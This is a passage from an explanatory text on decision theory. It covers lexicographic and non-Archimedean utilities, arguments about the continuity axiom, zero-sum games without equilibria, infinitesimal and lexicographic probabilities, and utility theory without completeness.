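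To guarantee finitely many levels, we need another axiom. Fishburn proposed one, but Nakamura objects that it does not refer directly to preferences and gives an alternative that does. In a series of options, each worse than the one before, the step from the first to the second may be infinitely greater than the step from the second to the third, which may be infinitely greater than the next step, and so on. Nakamura's axiom allows at most n − 1 such drops in step size in a row. Together with Hausner's axioms, it holds exactly when n components are enough to represent the preferences. If n is 1, it allows no drops and is equivalent to continuity.

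### How far the preferences determine the components

A real-valued linear utility is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. With two components, Blume and colleagues' uniqueness result allows any change of the form

u₁′ = αu₁ + c₁

u₂′ = γu₁ + βu₂ + c₂,

where α and β are positive and the other constants can be any real numbers. With more components, each can absorb any multiple of the components above it. The coefficients form a lower-triangular matrix with positive entries on the diagonal. McCarthy and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many levels, provided that the utility has no superfluous components.

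Adding a multiple of u₁ to u₂ leaves the preferences unchanged, as it did for the hospital's utilities, but adding even a small multiple of u₂ to u₁ would change them. If the first component were u₁ + 0.001u₂, the patient would accept a risk of death of just under one in a thousand to get A instead of B.

The freedom in u₂ limits how we can interpret it. With α = β = 1, γ = −3 and no added constants, the patient's utilities become

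u(D) = (0, 0), u(B) = (1, −3), u(A) = (1, −2).

The second component now gives death the highest value, yet the ranking of lotteries is the same as before, so it does not measure how good an outcome is apart from the risk of death. It is meaningful only for comparing lotteries with the same chance of death, where it is as unique as an ordinary linear utility.

### Fishburn's preference intervals

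Nakamura describes Hausner's method as nonconstructive because it proves that a utility exists without showing how to find its values. In 1971 Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gave a direct derivation using intervals of preference, where the interval from y to x contains all the options ranked between them.

We measure an option z in this interval by comparing it with mixtures of x and y. These mixtures improve as the probability of x rises, so they switch from worse than z to better than z at a single probability. Under continuity, z is exactly as good as the mixture at this probability, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assigns utilities. Without continuity, this probability still exists, but z may be better or worse than the mixture there. Nakamura proves that using this probability as the value of z gives a linear function that never reverses a strict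 preference, although it may give the same value to two options that are not equally good.

The procedure gives the patient's first component when applied to the interval from D to A. B is worse than a sure A but better than every mixture of A and D with any chance of death, so its switching point is 1, the same value as A's. The switching point of every lottery in this interval is its chance of survival. The interval from B to A contains only lotteries with no chance of death, and there the switching point is the chance of a good result, which is the second component.

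Fishburn shows that intervals fall into equivalence classes and that these account for the levels of the lexicographic utility. The intervals from D to A and from D to B belong to one class, and the interval from B to A belongs to another. McCarthy and colleagues interpret the relation between classes in terms of probability. One interval is infinitely greater than another if any chance of the first improvement, however small, outweighs a correspondingly almost certain chance of the second.

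### Herzberg's hyperreal utilities

If there are finitely many components, we can write them as a single number u₁ + εu₂ + ε²u₃ and so on, where ε is an infinitesimal. Hausner's theorem therefore also provides utilities in a non-Archimedean field. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) gives a shorter derivation of hyperreal utilities, starting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem.

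Herzberg selects a finite list of outcomes, x₁ to xₙ, to have infinite value. He keeps completeness, transitivity and independence but replaces continuity with two other conditions. The first requires continuity only for lotteries that give the listed outcomes zero probability. The second requires that any chance of xₖ, however small, makes a lottery better than every lottery that involves only ordinary outcomes and those earlier on the list.

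Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a real utility U to every lottery over ordinary outcomes. The pair (p, (1 − p)U(y)) then represents a lottery that gives x₁ with probability p and otherwise an ordinary lottery y. By the second condition, a lottery with a higher p is always preferred. If two lotteries have the same p, independence makes their ranking depend only on y. Repeating this step for x₂ and the later outcomes adds one component each time. Herzberg then chooses an infinite hyperreal number I and uses its powers to combine the components into a single number, so that xₖ has utility Iᵏ. Preferences have a linear hyperreal utility with these values if and only if they satisfy the five axioms.

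Herzberg's main historical example is Pascal's wager, the argument that one should seek God because salvation would be infinitely valuable. If salvation has an infinite utility I and worldly outcomes have real utilities, even a one-in-a-billion chance of salvation is worth I/1,000,000,000, which is greater than any real number.

The patient has an infinitely bad outcome instead of an infinitely good one, but we can apply the theorem to the reversed ranking and then change the signs. This gives

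u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0, u(D) = −I.

With real utilities, the agent would always accept some positive risk of death to get A instead of B. The same formula now gives an infinitesimal threshold, 1/(1 + I), so no positive real probability is below it.

Hausner's theorem covers more preferences than Herzberg's. Nakamura's investor has no infinitely good or bad outcome, since any return can be offset by a sufficient chance of a higher or lower one. The investor gives unlimited priority to the expected return as a whole, and these preferences violate continuity even over ordinary returns. Herzberg's conditions therefore fail, but the utility x − εx², with ε infinitesimal, represents the investor's preferences.

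### Whether people's attitudes to risk support continuity

Expected utility theory remains workable without continuity, but this does not settle whether a rational agent may violate the axiom. The most familiar argument for continuity concerns everyday risks of death, as in the earlier example of crossing a street for a ten-dollar bill.

1. People knowingly accept a slightly higher risk of death for small gains, for example by driving to the cinema.
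2. They are not making a mistake when they do this.
3. Anyone who does this does not give avoiding death unlimited priority over small gains.
4. If avoiding death does not have unlimited priority, nothing else does either.
5. Therefore, rational preferences satisfy continuity.

One objection to the first premise is that people ignore such risks rather than weigh them. Someone who never thinks about road accidents on the way to the cinema has not decided that the film is worth the risk. This may explain many cases, but plenty of people know that driving can be fatal and still drive for pleasure, so the premise seems true of them.

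The patient can reject the second premise and say that these people would stay at home if they took death seriously enough. But most people who think about the risks keep driving, and the patient's priorities, though consistent, are hard to live by.

The third premise is correct, since someone who accepts even one positive risk of death for a gain does not give avoiding death unlimited priority over that gain. Refusals are less conclusive because no finite number of choices can refute continuity or the Archimedean axiom.

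The fourth premise is doubtful because death is not the worst possible outcome. McCarthy and colleagues report a common counterexample with three outcomes: an extra dollar, a comfortable status quo and being tortured to death. Many authors consider it at least rationally permissible to prefer the status quo to every lottery between the other two. A defender of continuity can reply, as before, that going out to collect a dollar also slightly raises the chance of meeting a murderous kidnapper. The counterexample is more persuasive as a judgement about what is rationally permissible than as a description of how people behave.

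Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that rational people may accept small risks, but if rationality requires continuity, it must also be irrational to refuse every such risk. A money pump cannot establish this, because each trade the patient willingly makes leads to a lexicographically higher utility, so no series of such trades can leave the patient with the original lottery minus a fee. The argument is therefore better evidence that most people satisfy continuity than that everyone should.

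McCarthy and colleagues also discuss a second form of the axiom, which concerns limits. If every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. Let x be the status quo, y torture, and z torture plus a dollar. Someone who gives avoiding torture unlimited priority prefers any chance of escaping it to an extra dollar, but still prefers torture with the dollar to torture without it. These preferences violate the second form. The two forms are equivalent for preferences that satisfy completeness and independence.

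Other reasons for dropping continuity do not depend on judgements about extreme outcomes. Blume and colleagues describe how Chipman used lexicographic utilities to explain why someone might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Such a person first maximises the chance of reaching some target level of wealth, and then maximises expected utility. According to McCarthy and colleagues, dropping continuity in ethics seems a natural way to keep most of the economist John Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism while avoiding the "repugnant conclusion". This is the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. These are reasons to have the more general theory, but they do not show that any particular person's preferences violate continuity.

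### Critch's account of strong preferences

The mathematician Andrew Critch proposes a way to keep real-valued utility without treating violations of continuity as irrational. In *VNM expected utility theory*, he objects that the axiom would require someone who prefers green socks to red ones to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green pair. He suggests interpreting von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as describing only strong preferences, meaning those comparable in some non-zero ratio to the strongest preferences in a given context.

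In a context that includes immortality, the preference for green socks is not strong, so a real-valued utility gives both pairs of socks the same value. In a context that includes only socks and ice cream, the same preference may be strong enough to give them different values. An agent can use the first utility to make decisions and the second to break ties. Together they form a lexicographic utility with two components. For the patient, the utility in the larger context is the chance of survival, and in the context of A and B alone it is the chance of a good result.

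Critch argues that the difference between Hausner's theory and the original one rarely matters in practice. Someone who cannot immediately tell which of two options gives the better chance of immortality should usually keep thinking, because even a tiny difference outweighs any preference about socks. The second component matters only when there is no time left to think, as when two online auctions for socks are about to end at the same time.

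This account explains well what the first component represents, and Fishburn's preference intervals make it precise. But it changes the meaning of indifference, because the patient's first component gives A and B the same value although the patient strictly prefers A. A patient who used only that component might choose the fair result over the good one even when either was available for certain. The account also assumes that each context has some strongest preferences. This holds when there are finitely many outcomes and the agent is not indifferent among them all, but it fails for the endless series of prizes, where every preference is infinitely weaker than some other.

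Critch applies his account to a remark by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says there is no finite number of years N for which he would prefer an 80.0001 per cent chance of living N years to an 80 per cent chance of living forever and a 0.0001 per cent chance of living a googolplex years. Critch suggests that Yudkowsky may give immortality unlimited priority over finite lifespans. However, a real-valued utility can also produce this preference. If living N years is worth 1 − 1/N and living forever is worth 10, the first option is always worth less than 1 and the second more than 8. No real-valued linear utility can represent the preference if the value of a finite life grows without bound, because for a large enough N, 80.0001 per cent of that value would exceed the value of the second option. Yudkowsky says that he loves life "without limit or upper bound", which makes Critch's interpretation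 plausible.

### Zero-sum games without an equilibrium

Much of game theory depends on expected utility, and for many years theorists assumed that game theory would still work without the continuity axiom. Robert Thrall, in an exposition of Hausner's work, wrote that non-Archimedean utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and later writers repeated the claim. Fishburn admits in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* that he had believed it too, and then gives counterexamples.

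In a two-person zero-sum game, the players have opposite preferences. Each can use a mixed strategy, which means choosing a move at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. With real-valued linear utilities, every such game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium.

Fishburn's first example is equivalent to the following game. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a large prize if both choose heads, a small prize if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Any chance of the large prize matters more to her than any chance of the small one, and Ben wants to minimise what she maximises. If Ann chooses heads with probability a and Ben chooses heads with probability p, her utility is

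(ap, (1 − a)(1 − p)).

We can check every possible value of p.

- If p is positive, Ann should always choose heads, because this maximises her chance of the large prize. But if she always chooses heads, Ben should always choose tails, so p cannot be positive.
- If p is zero, Ann cannot win the large prize, so she should always choose tails. But then Ben should always choose heads, so p cannot be zero.

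The game therefore has no equilibrium. Ann does not even have a strategy that maximises the utility she can guarantee. If a is positive, Ben's best reply is tails, which leaves her with (0, 1 − a). She does better as a gets smaller, but there is no smallest positive real number, and if a is zero, Ben switches to heads and she wins nothing. Ben does have a best cautious strategy, which is always to choose tails.

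In another of Fishburn's games, both players have a cautious strategy but there is still no equilibrium. Ann wins if the two choices match, and between options with the same chance of winning she prefers to choose heads more often. If Ann chooses heads with probability a and Ben with probability p, her utility is (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), a). The cautious strategy for both players is to choose heads half the time. But if Ben does this, Ann wins half the time whatever she chooses, so the tie-breaker leads her always to choose heads. Ben should then always choose tails. Equilibrium in the ordinary version of this game depends on Ann being indifferent between heads and tails, and the tie-breaker means she never is.

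Some of the standard theory still holds. Fishburn proves that if an equilibrium exists, its strategies are the players' best cautious ones, and that if there are several equilibria, they are all equally good for each player. But even a game with only two moves for each player may have no equilibrium, and he concludes that game theory without continuity seems "rather barren".

This conclusion depends on limiting players to real probabilities. Suppose that in the first game the large prize is worth 1 and the small prize is worth an infinitesimal ε, and that both players choose heads with probability ε/(1 + ε). Ann's expected utility is 1 × ε/(1 + ε) if she chooses heads and ε × 1/(1 + ε) if she chooses tails, which are equal. Ben is also indifferent, so this is an equilibrium. The second game has an equilibrium in which Ann chooses heads half the time and Ben chooses heads with probability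 1/2 − ε/2. Both games therefore have equilibria if the probabilities can come from the same field as the utilities, although in the first game Ann and Ben would need a way of randomising that gives heads a positive chance smaller than every positive real number. In *Non-Archimedean zero-sum games*, Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2021) extend linear programming to non-Archimedean numbers to develop an algorithm that searches for equilibria in games with infinite and infinitesimal payoffs.

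## Infinitesimal probabilities and gambles with no fair price

The patient violates continuity because they consider death infinitely worse than the other outcomes. Someone with real-valued utilities can also violate continuity because of their beliefs, if they regard one event as possible but infinitely less likely than another. The options in this case are gambles, which assign a real-valued payoff, measured in units of utility, to each possible state of the world. We infer the person's probabilities from their preferences among gambles.

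### De Finetti's fair prices

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti based probability on fair prices. In his theory, as Pedersen and Alexander set it out, every gamble has bounded payoffs and a fair price, a real number p such that a person is indifferent between the gamble and a sure payoff of p. A person's probability of rain is their fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

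Prices are coherent if no finite combination of trades at those prices guarantees a loss of at least some fixed amount. Suppose someone's price is 0.6 for the rain ticket and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. They will pay 1.1 for the pair, which always pays 1, so they are sure to lose 0.1. Coherent prices behave like expected values. For example, the price of two gambles together is the sum of their prices.

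Two gambles pose problems for this theory. The first is a ticket that pays 1 if a spinner, equally likely to stop at any point on its dial, stops exactly at the top. The ticket cannot lose and might win, so it seems better than nothing, and its price should be positive. But tickets for n different points are together worth less than a sure payoff of 1, so each is worth less than 1/n. This holds for every n, so the ticket is worth less than any positive sum, and no real number can be its price. Biasing the spinner doesn't solve the problem, because fewer than n tickets can be worth 1/n or more, so at most countably many of the dial's uncountably many points can have tickets with a positive real price.

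The second gamble is a version of the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game pays 1 if this happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each toss adds 1/2 to the expected payoff. If we cancelled every payoff after toss 2N, the game would be worth N. The full game never pays less than this shortened game and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than N for every N.

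De Finetti's theory avoids both problems. It excludes the game because the game's payoffs are unbounded, and it allows a price of zero for the spinner ticket because giving the ticket away does not guarantee a loss. But someone who prices the ticket at zero is indifferent between having it and not having it. The spinner is a counterexample only if we accept weak dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some state.

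Allowing infinity as a price for the St Petersburg game isn't enough, because infinity plus 1 is still infinity and the person should prefer the game plus 1 to the game alone. An infinite hyperreal value avoids this, but it has a surprising consequence. Let W be the game above, which pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ if the first head comes on toss n, and toss a second coin to decide between two other gambles' payoffs. If it lands heads, X pays 1 and Y pays 2ⁿ. If it lands tails, they swap. All three gambles have a 1/2 chance of paying 1, a 1/4 chance of paying 2, a 1/8 chance of paying 4, and so on. Yet in every state

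X + Y = 2W + 1.

If X, Y and W had the same value v, then 2v would equal 2v + 1, which is impossible for both real and hyperreal numbers. We could value X and Y at an infinite number I and W at I − 1/2, but then a gamble's value would depend on more than the probability of each payoff. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to require bounded utilities, which would rule out the St Petersburg game but not the spinner.

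### Lexicographic probabilities

In 1991 Blume and colleagues developed a theory in which a person's beliefs are a list of probability distributions. The person compares gambles by their expected utility under the first distribution and uses each later one only to break ties.

For example, suppose a coin can land heads, tails or on its edge. The first distribution gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and the second gives the edge probability 1. Writing the two expected payoffs as a pair, we get

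- (1/2, 0) for a ticket that pays 1 on heads
- (1/2, 1) for a ticket that pays 1 on heads or the edge
- (0, 1) for a ticket that pays 1 on the edge
- (0.005, 0) for a ticket that pays 0.01 on heads.

The person prefers the second ticket to the first, as weak dominance requires. They also prefer the edge ticket to nothing, but would give it up for even a tiny payoff on heads. This violates continuity, because no mixture of the heads ticket and nothing is exactly as good as the edge ticket.

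Blume and colleagues therefore require only conditional continuity, which applies the continuity axiom only to options that differ in a single state. If three options differ only in what happens when the coin lands on its edge, the middle-ranked one must be exactly as good as some mixture of the other two. The patient would violate even this condition, because they would refuse any mixture with a chance of death, however the coin landed. Suppose a person is not indifferent among all options, and their preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence and conditional continuity, and rank prizes the same way in every state. Then their preferences can be represented by a real-valued linear utility and a list of probability distributions no longer than the number of states.

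Lexicographic probabilities also let a person update their beliefs after learning that an event of probability zero has happened. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined here because it divides by the probability of the event. With a list, the person discards every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditions the rest on the event. If they learn that the coin landed neither heads nor tails, they discard the first distribution and use the second. Halpern (2018) notes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that such cases matter in game theory, where a player may need to plan for a move they were certain an opponent would not make.

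The distributions in a list can also overlap. In one of Halpern's examples, the first distribution gives probability 1/2 to each of two states, which we can call heads and tails, and the second gives heads probability 1. The person prefers a ticket paying 1 on heads to one paying 1 on tails, but prefers the tails ticket if it pays anything more than 1. The heads ticket therefore has no fair price, since it is worth more than 1/2 but less than any real number above 1/2. Conditional probabilities alone cannot produce these preferences. Hammond proved that, for finitely many states, conditional probabilities defined for every possible event correspond exactly to lists whose distributions do not overlap.

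### Infinitesimal probabilities

We can combine two distributions into one by giving the second an infinitesimal weight ε. For the coin that can land on its edge, heads and tails then each have probability (1 − ε)/2, and the edge has probability ε. With more distributions, the later ones get weights ε, ε² and so on, and the first gets the remainder. Because ε is not zero, we can now condition on the edge by ordinary division.

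Halpern treats two representations of belief as equivalent if they rank all real-valued gambles the same way. For finitely many states, every list of distributions is equivalent to an infinitesimal probability, and vice versa. To convert an infinitesimal probability into a list, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + 3ε and tails with probability 1/2 − 3ε, where ε is infinitesimal. Rounding to the nearest real numbers gives the first distribution, (1/2, 1/2). The remainder is ε times (3, −3), which has a negative entry and so is not a probability distribution. But adding a multiple of the first distribution to (3, −3) doesn't change the ranking of gambles, so we can add six times (1/2, 1/2) to get (6, 0), then rescale to (1, 0). Halpern's list for this coin is therefore (1/2, 1/2) followed by (1, 0). The 3 doesn't appear in the list because the ranking of real-valued gambles doesn't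 depend on the size of the infinitesimal.

On the spinner, we can give each point probability ε. If the dial has circumference 1, an arc of length ℓ can have probability ℓ + ε if it includes both endpoints, ℓ if it includes one and ℓ − ε if it includes neither. These probabilities add up correctly. For example, a single point has probability ε and the rest of the dial has probability 1 − ε. Rotating an arc doesn't change its probability.

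However, this symmetry cannot hold for every set of points. Suppose we mark the top of the dial and every point reached from it by turning clockwise one radian at a time. No point gets marked twice, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the marked set clockwise by one radian gives the same set without its starting point. If rotation preserved probabilities, the starting point would therefore have probability zero. So if every point has positive probability, either some sets have no probability or rotation changes the probability of some sets. This is a drawback of requiring weak dominance on the spinner, and de Finetti's zero price avoids it.

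### Which levels each representation allows

With infinitely many states, every list of distributions still has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, but Halpern shows that some infinitesimal probabilities have no equivalent list. One example is a fair lottery over the natural numbers, where each number has infinitesimal probability ε and each ticket covers either finitely many numbers or all but finitely many. If a list of distributions gave the same ranking of tickets, each distribution would have to give all numbers the same probability, because the person is indifferent between tickets on any two single numbers. That probability cannot be positive, because the probabilities of enough numbers would then add up to more than 1. So every distribution gives each number probability zero, and the list cannot rank a ticket on one number above nothing, as the infinitesimal probability does.

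These preferences still have a lexicographic representation, as Hahn's theorem requires. Every gamble built from these tickets pays some constant c on all but finitely many numbers. We can represent the gamble by the pair (c, s), where s is the sum of its differences from c on the other numbers. A ticket on the number 3 becomes (0, 1), and a ticket on every number except 3 becomes (1, −1). The second entry gives each number a weight of 1, so its weights have an infinite total and cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. The theorem allows levels that are not probabilities. Alfréd Rényi had already used sequences of measures in the 1950s, and Halpern points out that Rényi's results depend on allowing infinite totals.

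A second difference is the order of the levels. Halpern's definition requires the distributions to be well-ordered, so any collection of them has a first member. In another of his examples, each natural number is infinitely more likely than every smaller one. We can represent this by giving the number n the probability ε^(1/(n + 1)), so that 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities ε, ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/3). A well-ordered list of distributions can't represent it, because one distribution would have to be the first to give some number n a positive probability. But n + 1 is infinitely more likely than n, so an even earlier distribution would have to give n + 1 a positive probability.

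Hahn's theorem allows these levels because it requires only that the non-zero entries of each list be well-ordered. A gamble that differs from a constant on finitely many numbers has finitely many non-zero entries, so there is always a first one. Both examples therefore still have a lexicographic structure, but they don't meet the stricter requirement of a well-ordered list of probability distributions.

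Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, reach a similar conclusion for a theory that gives every set of states a probability. They define the probability of a set as a kind of limit of its share in larger and larger finite samples of states. They show that, when states are equally weighted, any two different probabilities have a largest degree of infinitesimality at which they differ, even though these degrees are generally not well-ordered. Each probability is a well-ordered sum of terms, and the first term where two sums differ determines which is larger.

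In their theory, the probabilities of any two individual states have a positive real ratio, so no single state can be infinitely less likely than another. To model the coin with an edge, they would have to represent each result by an infinite set of states and choose samples in which the edge's set has a vanishing share. The spinner argument also applies because the theory assigns a probability to every set of points, so it cannot both give every point a positive probability and keep all probabilities the same under rotation.

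### Multiplying probabilities and utilities

If probabilities are infinitesimal and utilities are real, or the other way round, lists of real numbers are enough to calculate expected utility, because we only multiply a list by a real number. The problem arises when both are non-Archimedean and we have to multiply one list by another.

Suppose a treatment would give the patient A instead of B, a gain of 1, but adds an infinitesimal risk δ of death, which has infinite disutility I. The expected disutility of that risk is approximately δI, and its size depends on how δ compares with I.

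- If δ = 1/I², the cost is 1/I, which is infinitesimal, so the patient should accept the treatment.
- If δ = 1/√I, the cost is √I, which is infinite, so the patient should refuse.

We can't determine which case applies from separate lists for beliefs and values. In the first list, the risk is infinitely smaller than ordinary probabilities, and in the second, death is infinitely worse than ordinary losses, but neither list shows how the two gaps compare. Multiplying the lists entry by entry doesn't help, because (0, 1) for the risk and (1, 0) for the loss give (0, 0), which makes the risk of death irrelevant.

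A Hahn field puts infinitesimal probabilities and infinite utilities on a common scale, so they can be multiplied. For example, a probability of order ε² times a utility of order ε⁻¹ has order ε. Division is also useful for conditional probabilities, such as the probability of one event given another when both have infinitesimal probability.

The field makes the calculation possible, but we need the patient's preferences about infinitesimal risks of death to choose the exponents. If the patient accepts the treatment, the risk must be small enough to offset the infinite loss.

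### Pedersen and Alexander's coherence theorem

Pedersen and Alexander replace de Finetti's fair prices with comparisons between gambles. Preferring f to g, or being indifferent between them, commits the person to giving up g in exchange for f. A set of preferences is incoherent if some finite series of these exchanges, scaled by positive real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, satisfies

c₁g₁ + … + cₙgₙ ≥ c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ

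in every state, and at least one of two further conditions holds. Either the person would refuse to reverse one of the exchanges, or the total they give up dominates the total they receive, in whatever sense of dominance we have chosen.

For example, suppose someone strictly prefers betting 1 on heads against tails to not betting, and also strictly prefers betting 1 on tails against heads to not betting. The two bets cancel, so accepting both leaves them where they started. But they would refuse to reverse either exchange, so their preferences are incoherent. They can coherently accept both bets only if they are indifferent between each bet and not betting. Coherence also rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so the theory does not need to assume transitivity separately.

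The theorem has three parts.

1. Coherent preferences over any set of gambles can be extended coherently to any larger set.
2. Complete preferences over a vector space of gambles that includes all constant payoffs are coherent exactly when two conditions hold. Adding the same gamble to both sides of a comparison, or multiplying both sides by the same positive real number, never changes the ranking, and a gamble that dominates another is strictly better.
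3. Such preferences are coherent exactly when they have an expected value E in some ordered field containing the real numbers. This means that E is linear, gives a sure payoff of 1 the value 1, ranks gambles as the person does and gives a dominating gamble a higher value.

The third part follows from their embedding of ordered vector spaces in Hahn fields. Unlike de Finetti's theory, theirs does not require bounded payoffs or real prices, so it covers both the spinner and the St Petersburg game. It also allows any complete and transitive ranking of individual states by likelihood, however many states there are. For example, the states could be the ranks in ω₁, with higher ranks more likely, although no real-valued utility represents that order.

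A price of zero for the spinner ticket is coherent under de Finetti's standard of dominance but not under weak dominance, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the ticket is worth anything.

Judgments about gambles can also be incoherent in a way that appears only if people can trade irrational multiples of them. Pedersen and Alexander give an example in which the states are the positive fractions. Someone judges each of two gambles, g₁ and g₂, to be worse than nothing. Let α be a positive irrational number. For states above α, g₁ pays −(q + α)/(2αq) and g₂ pays 1, where q is the state. For states below α, both payoffs change sign. Then αg₁ + g₂ pays |q − α|/(2q), which is positive in every state, so the person would give up a sure gain. But if g₁ is multiplied by any positive fraction c instead of α, the combination loses money in the state q = c.

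Their payoffs are always real, so the theorem never involves multiplying two non-Archimedean values. It guarantees a field where we could multiply them, but its axioms do not establish whether products such as δI match anyone's preferences.

### Infinitesimal beliefs or infinitesimal stakes

In *When No Price Is Right*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues identify two common reasons for non-Archimedean preferences. Some gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, must be worth more than every real number. Others, such as the spinner ticket, are strictly better than an alternative, but by less than every positive real number. Like Pedersen and Alexander, they start from a person's willingness to trade. They assume that this depends only on the net change and that acceptable trades remain acceptable when combined in positive real amounts. They then represent the preferences by a utility function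 with hyperreal values. The person never has to think about infinitesimals, because every trade uses real quantities and the hyperreals appear only in the representation.

Their theory also covers Leonard Savage's account of choice, in which acts lead to consequences that need not be numbers, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's, in which an act yields a lottery in each state. In both settings they relax the usual assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state. The assumption fails, for example, if the prizes are sums in a foreign currency and the exchange rate differs between states.

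Blume and colleagues can attribute the violation of continuity to beliefs because they assume that the person values prizes the same way in every state. Without that assumption, it is harder to tell whether beliefs or values cause the violation. Suppose someone would trade a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands on its edge for any positive payoff on heads. They may give the edge an infinitesimal probability ε and value money equally in every state. But they would have the same preferences if they gave all three results probability 1/3 and multiplied the utility of money in each by three times the result's original probability, which is 3ε for the edge. The preferences are the same because only the product of probability and utility affects the ranking.

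### Negligible differences as ties

In the theories so far, an infinitely small difference can break a tie. The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann proposed a theory of qualitative utility that treats such differences as ties. Outcomes can have hyperreal utilities, but one positive expected utility counts as greater than another only if the difference is not infinitesimal relative to the larger of the two.

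Under this rule, a spinner ticket worth ε is still better than nothing, because the difference between ε and zero is as large as ε itself. But someone who already has a sure payoff of 1 is indifferent to receiving the ticket as well, because ε is negligible compared with 1. The same happens if a fair coin pays 1 on heads and gives either the ticket or nothing on tails. The two gambles have expected utilities of 1/2 + ε/2 and 1/2, which count as equal, although the ticket alone is strictly better than nothing. Lehmann's theory therefore gives up independence as well as continuity.

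The utilities also need a meaningful zero. If I is infinite, outcomes worth I and I + 1 are tied, but subtracting I from both gives 0 and 1, which are not tied. Such a shift never changes the ranking in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory or in Hausner's.

Lehmann's rule suits someone who thinks no decision should depend on an infinitely small advantage. But it lets a person be indifferent between two gambles when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better, which weak dominance forbids.

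## Preferences that are incomplete as well as non-Archimedean

A person may prefer neither of two options without regarding them as equally good. No single real-valued utility can represent such a preference, because two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Incompleteness is therefore a second reason a real-valued utility may not exist, and it can occur with or without a consideration that has unlimited priority.

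Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called the completeness axiom "very dubious", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Groups provide clear examples of incomplete preferences. A committee that ranks one option above another only when every member agrees will leave many pairs unranked, even if each member can compare every pair.

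### Incomparability and unlimited priority

Suppose three patients compare a guaranteed fair result (B) with a treatment that leads to a good result (A) with probability 0.7 and death (D) with probability 0.3.

- The first patient has a real-valued utility with u(D) = 0, u(B) = 0.7 and u(A) = 1, and so regards the two as equally good.
- The second patient cannot decide whether u(B) should be 0.5 or 0.9, and prefers one option to another only if both values support it. This patient prefers the treatment if its chance of a good result is at least 0.9, prefers B if that chance is at most 0.5, and cannot compare the two in between.
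- The third patient gives avoiding death unlimited priority, and prefers B.

If the treatment's chance of a good result rises to 0.71, the first patient prefers the improved treatment, since by transitivity any improvement breaks a tie. The second still cannot compare the two options. The third still prefers B, and would even if the chance were 0.999999.

To detect unlimited priority in general, we have to improve the outranked consideration. If one treatment carries a 2 per cent risk of death and another carries 3 per cent, no improvement in the survivors' results will make the third patient choose the second treatment, but cutting its risk of death to 1 per cent will. A single slight improvement also proves little, because it leaves most ordinary strict preferences in place too. Priority is unlimited only if no gain in the lower consideration, however large, makes up for even the smallest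 loss in the higher one.

The test can also make incomparable options look tied. Suppose someone ranks treatments by the chance of survival and refuses to compare different treatments with the same chance. This person counts only a higher chance of survival as an improvement, and any such improvement to one of two unranked treatments makes it preferred to the other. So if a slight improvement leaves two options unranked, they were not tied, but if every improvement produces a ranking, they may have been either tied or incomparable.

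Refusing a trade is also ambiguous. The second and third patients may both refuse to exchange B for the treatment, the second because they cannot compare the two and keep what they have, and the third because they prefer B. If they instead had the treatment and were offered B, the third would accept and the second might again refuse.

### One utility or a set of utilities

The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness was the only axiom of expected utility that is hard to accept even as a norm. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) drops it. An Aumann utility is a linear utility that gives p a higher expected utility than q if the person prefers p to q, and the same expected utility if they regard p and q as equally good. It may rank incomparable options in any way, so a higher expected utility does not imply a preference.

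For the undecided patient, with u(D) = 0 and u(A) = 1, any value of u(B) strictly between 0.5 and 0.9 gives an Aumann utility. With u(B) = 0.7, a treatment with a 0.8 chance of a good result has a higher utility than B, although the patient cannot compare them. We therefore cannot recover the preference from the utility. Maximising the utility finds an option that the patient does not consider worse than any other available, but it does not find all such options.

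Aumann (1964) reported in a correction under the same title that the paper's Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger Archimedean assumption. Theorem C needs a corresponding change. Herzberg's later work relies on Theorem A, which provides the one-directional utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that without completeness utility would become a vector, but they gave no details. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked the idea out in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). They represent a preference by a set of utilities. A lottery p is at least as good as q exactly when p's expected value is at least as high as q's under every utility in the set. The undecided patient's set has two utilities, one with u(B) = 0.5 and one with u(B) = 0.9.

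Their theorem covers lotteries over any compact metric space of outcomes, such as a finite set or the sums of money between £0 and £100. A transitive preference has a representation of this kind, with continuous utilities, if and only if it satisfies independence and a continuity condition. The condition is that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach p and q respectively, then p is at least as good as q.

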